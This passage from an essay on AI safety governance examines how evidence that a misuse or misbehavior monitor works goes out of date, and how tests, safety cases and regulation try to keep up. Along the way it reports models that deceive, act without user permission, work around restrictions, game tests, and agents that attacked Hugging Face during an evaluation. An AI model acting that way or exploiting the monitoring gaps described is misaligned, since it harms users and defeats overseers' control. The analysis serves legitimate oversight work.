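By October 22, OpenAI had replaced the system in which an estimated 75 to 94 percent of agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. It had fixed the gap in long sessions even earlier, so that finding was out of date before the exercise ended. The researchers had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published, so the public had independent evidence only about the July system and had to rely on OpenAI's account of the October one.

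The 93 days overstate OpenAI's own delay, though. The company received a full 61-page report and had the right to redact sensitive information from the public version, so it saw the findings and could act on them before publication. Some of the 72 days presumably went to writing and deciding what to publish, which doesn't affect how long a monitor takes to test.

Outside reviewers could work faster if they didn't have to start from scratch each time. A permanent team would already know the code when a new model arrived, and it could publish sooner if it agreed on redaction rules before finding anything embarrassing. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees.

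### More frequent changes, faster tests

Evidence that a monitor works can become outdated with each release of the model it watches, since the new model may reveal less of its reasoning or misbehave in a new way. It can also become outdated when engineers replace the monitor's own model, rewrite its prompt or accidentally disconnect a source of traffic.

New products and attacks belong on the list too, but they affect the model as well as the monitor. A new jailbreak can get past both the monitor and the model's own refusals, and a new tool gives the model something else to misuse. The evidence for the model's safety therefore also goes out of date more often than new versions of the model are released.

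How often the evidence expires is only half of the comparison. The other half is how long it takes to renew. Suppose that changes serious enough to void the evidence arrive at random, on average λ times a month, and that a new round of testing takes L months. The chance that no such change arrives during the testing is

chance that the evidence is still current = e^(−λL)

The table applies this to invented rates. The last row uses the 140 days it took, in an earlier example, to detect a drop in recall from 95 to 80 percent on a service with ten harmful sessions a day.

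| What the team tests | Voiding changes a month | Time to renew the evidence | Chance that it is still current |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.5 | 2 months | 37% |
| The monitor, on saved examples of common harm | 1.5 | 1 week | 71% |
| The monitor, through an outside review like METR's | 1.5 | 93 days | 1% |
| The monitor, through random audits for rare harm | 1.5 | 140 days | 0.1% |

In this example, evidence about the monitor goes out of date three times as often as evidence about the model, but a one-week test more than compensates for this. When the harm is rare, the test takes so long that its evidence is almost certain to be out of date by the time it finishes.

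The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that every change invalidates every result. A new threshold for Spanish doesn't affect results for Hindi. If only one change in five affects a given result, the last row rises to about 25 percent and the one-week test to 93 percent. So an operator can gain a lot by working out which results a change affects instead of discarding all of them.

A developer can also make fewer changes. Help Net Security reports that in August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to assess the model's behavior and validate its safeguards. By November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases. thezvi thinks the releases should be slower still. GPT-6.1 Astra would have followed GPT-6 Astra by about a month, and he argues that the company could do without it.

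*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues for common rules because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to competitors. Under its proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it doesn't specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass. Even a strict version would slow only the developers, while attackers and users would keep changing at their own pace.

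### What makes a monitor easier to assure

The claim that a monitor works can be much narrower than the claim that a model is safe. A developer needs to know how far it can trust a model in every situation the model might encounter, and OpenAI concedes that nobody can test this exhaustively. For a misuse monitor, the claim might only be that it flags 95 percent of requests for help with weapons on a list of known ones, and at most 0.1 percent of other requests. A team that already has the test cases can check this within days.

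A misbehavior monitor needs a broader claim, because it has to catch whatever the model does wrong, including things nobody thought to list. That claim is nearly as open-ended as the claim about the model. Even with a narrow claim, if the harm is rare, the company would still struggle to collect the 59 representative incidents it needs to show 95 percent recall.

The monitor's clearer advantage is that it can be tested on recorded traffic. A team can run a new monitor over last month's sessions overnight and see what it would have flagged in each session, at least up to the first point where it would have blocked something. The same recordings can't test a new agent, because the agent would take different steps and the files, websites and people it dealt with would respond differently. To test it, the team has to rebuild the environment and let the agent act.

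This works well when the monitor is what changed. When the watched model changes, however, the recordings show only what its predecessor did. They also contain nothing from products that haven't launched or from customers whose data the company discards.

Repairing a monitor is also usually faster. Retraining a small classifier can take minutes, whereas a flaw in a model can lead its developer to cancel a release. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to proceed without the user's permission. The company hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model and release a later version.

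But quick retraining helps only after someone has found the failure and labeled examples of it, and there are no examples of traffic that nobody has seen before. Quick repairs may also tempt a company to leave the underlying problem alone. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi objects to relying on monitors to catch models that keep trying to get around their restrictions, because the models will get better at it. He argues that monitoring is fine as an extra defense, but that patching one symptom after another sets a company up for a serious failure later. A company that has to repair its monitor after every model release has reason to look harder at the model.

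The last advantage is that an operator can restore an old monitor within minutes if the new version is faulty. This reverses the operator's own mistakes but doesn't help against a new attack, which the old monitor is no better at catching. The advantage also isn't unique to monitors, since a company can withdraw a model too. OpenAI took an internal model offline for a time while it built new safeguards, as thezvi describes.

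Neither kind of rollback recovers stolen data or withdraws instructions that a user has already copied. In the earlier audit example, a drop in recall let through 210 extra harmful sessions in the two weeks before the operator noticed. If a faulty update had caused the drop, restoring the old monitor in ten minutes instead of a day would have prevented about 15 further sessions, while noticing the drop a week earlier would have prevented 105. If a single missed session could cause a catastrophe, the operator has to test the update before it goes live, and then faces the same deadline pressure as a team testing a model.

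### Who checks the tests?

Continuous testing depends on labels, auditing models, planted cases and alarm thresholds, all of which can go out of date. Someone has to check them, and that check may need checking too, a process that would never end if every check required another.

An experiment by Sandoval and Topcu shows why the second check matters. They had a language model judge whether the verdicts followed the operator's policy. By its judgments, the method's corrections improved all six combinations of classifier and dataset. But when they scored the same verdicts against human labels, the classifier agreed with people less often after the correction in two of the six.

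The judge's labels matched the human labels in 92 to 93 percent of cases. Those two combinations had started with a higher match rate than that, so bringing them closer to the judge made them match the human labels less often. An operator who relied only on the judge would have recorded a success each time.

Staged tests also need checking, since newer models may recognize them as tests. OpenAI therefore compares test results with behavior in real use. It found that models that do a lot of "metagaming," which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, because one would expect a model to behave better when it knows someone is testing it. Still, the models that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use.

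So a test can get the rate of misbehavior wrong and still rank models roughly correctly. If the same is true of tests of monitors, they could help an operator choose the better of two versions. They couldn't show that either version meets a minimum recall, because that requires an accurate recall estimate.

In practice, an operator can stop after a few levels of checking, because the remaining errors shrink quickly. Suppose a monitor misses 5 percent of harmful cases, an auditing model fails to recognize a fifth of those, and a person fails to recognize a fifth of the cases the auditing model missed. If all three examined everything, only 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.2 percent, of harmful cases would get past them.

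This assumes the three checks make independent mistakes. If a tenth of the monitor's misses are of a kind that none of the three recognizes, those cases alone come to 0.5 percent, and a fourth check with the same blind spot would catch none of them. An operator gains more from a different type of evidence, such as network logs or reports from victims. For instance, Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion without help from OpenAI's monitors, though evidence from victims arrives after the harm.

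### Approving the process instead of each version

If an operator can't get every version reviewed in time, a reviewer could instead approve the process for changing the system. The operator could then release new versions without fresh approval, provided it followed that process.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for some medical devices. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans in 2022, and in December 2024 it issued final guidance on using them for devices with AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The plan has three parts:

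1. A description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result against fixed criteria and release the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in images from two brands of scanner. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to add a third brand, but only if the program detects at least 92 percent of strokes in 500 images from that brand.

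These plans can cover only changes that keep the device within its intended use, so the stroke program could not start diagnosing tumors. The manufacturer also has to describe each change in enough detail to test it and to let the FDA judge it in advance. A promise to improve the algorithm as needed would not qualify. A significant change outside the plan goes through the ordinary review.

Such a plan would suit routine work on an AI monitor, such as retraining it on fresh examples of a known harm or adjusting the threshold for one language. It would help little when the watched model has unfamiliar abilities or when a type of misuse appears that nobody has described, because nobody could write the right test beforehand. These changes are also the most likely to make earlier evidence about the monitor worthless.

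The medical plans also govern changes that the manufacturer makes, while much of a monitor's drift comes from what other people do. Medical software can drift too when hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients, but patients don't try to fool it, as some users do with a monitor. Approving the process would save reviewers time on routine updates, which they could spend on new models and attacks. The operator would still have to measure what its monitor misses in use. It would also need an outside body to approve its plan, as the FDA does for medical software, rather than approving the plan itself.

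### Safety cases with a performance floor

A safety case can account for changes the operator didn't make if it includes measurements that continue after launch. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats applying safeguards as part of developing an AI system, so a safety case can cover the monitor as well as the model.

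In their 2024 framework for advanced AI safety cases, Clymer and colleagues proposed that the developer keep checking the safety case for as long as the system is deployed. Sandoval and Topcu apply this to a safety classifier. The operator commits to a minimum level of adherence, which is the share of final verdicts that agree with its policy. If adherence falls below that level, the safety case no longer holds.

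Like the accuracy figure for the self-harm detector, adherence is a poor measure when harm is rare, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right almost every time. The floor would have to apply to recall, which Sandoval and Topcu check separately before they accept a repair. But measuring recall on rare harm requires slow audits, so a floor on recall has the same cadence problem.

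*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes partly automating the upkeep of a safety case, using methods from self-driving cars. The proposed system connects the claims in the argument to measurements from the running system. If a measurement crosses its limit, the developer knows which claims to review. For example, if a random audit finds ten misses in two weeks when the limit is eight, the claim about the monitor's recall is no longer supported, and neither is any claim that relies on it, such as the claim that the model can safely use the internet.

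If the harm is rare, the audit might find nothing for months whether or not the monitor works, and the safety case would look sound only because nobody had enough data. An expiration date would partly fix this. A company could decide that its evidence about a monitor expires 30 days after the company replaces the monitored model, and that the new model loses internet access if nobody has renewed the evidence by then. The tests would take just as long, but a late test would restrict the company's model instead of leaving people at risk from undetected attacks.

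In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star." It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems develop new and complex behavior at each level of capability.

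Several of the guidelines concern the process around the monitor. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists live monitoring with high recall, alerts that reach a person on call, and transcripts that nobody can edit afterwards. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each safety case and any of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

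OpenAI also recommends testing its sandboxes with checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. This would help with cadence more than the vetoes would. A team that tested its monitors the same way could start before the new model was finished and learn sooner if the model had begun to behave in ways the monitors didn't detect. Later training could still change the model, so the team would have to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

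The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, where most of the drift described here takes place. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that it reviews both models and safeguards before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. Because external release is the last of these stages, a rule that requires a review before each stage does not set a date for the next test after launch, and the company needs a separate schedule for testing after launch.

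thezvi isn't sure that the September proposal would be enough, but thinks it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. Much depends on who can hold the company to it. Managers with a veto may still face pressure to let a run continue, and outsiders can't tell how strict their reviews are unless OpenAI publishes the results.

### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes close to requiring companies to retest their monitors. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to test how well their safeguards work, including under attack, and to test more thoroughly the more their safety argument relies on those safeguards. They also have to consider how likely the safeguards are to become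 more or less effective, which would include drift.

The code sets deadlines for documents, but no fixed interval for retesting a monitor:

| Duty under the code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Lighter tests of the model between full assessments | At trigger points that the company chooses |
| Update the report on a model's risks | When the company has grounds to believe that its safety argument no longer holds |
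| Send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Reassess its overall safety framework | At least every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds for concern |

If a monitor's miss rate rose as fast as that of the fixed jailbreak detector, six months would add about 3.5 percentage points.

A company can skip the six-month report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last one. This exception matters more than the interval. It makes sense for the model but less sense for the monitor, which can lose recall because of new users or attacks while the model stays the same. The company would still have to update its report once it had grounds to think its safety argument had failed, but a company that never audits its unflagged traffic is unlikely to find such grounds until after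 an incident.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets a similar timetable. Large developers must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither requirement specifies how often a company must measure a monitor's recall.

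OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the European and Californian rules. Its risk assessments apply to covered models that the company has deployed externally. They extend to internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in an internal evaluation, so a schedule of tests tied to external release might not have covered them.
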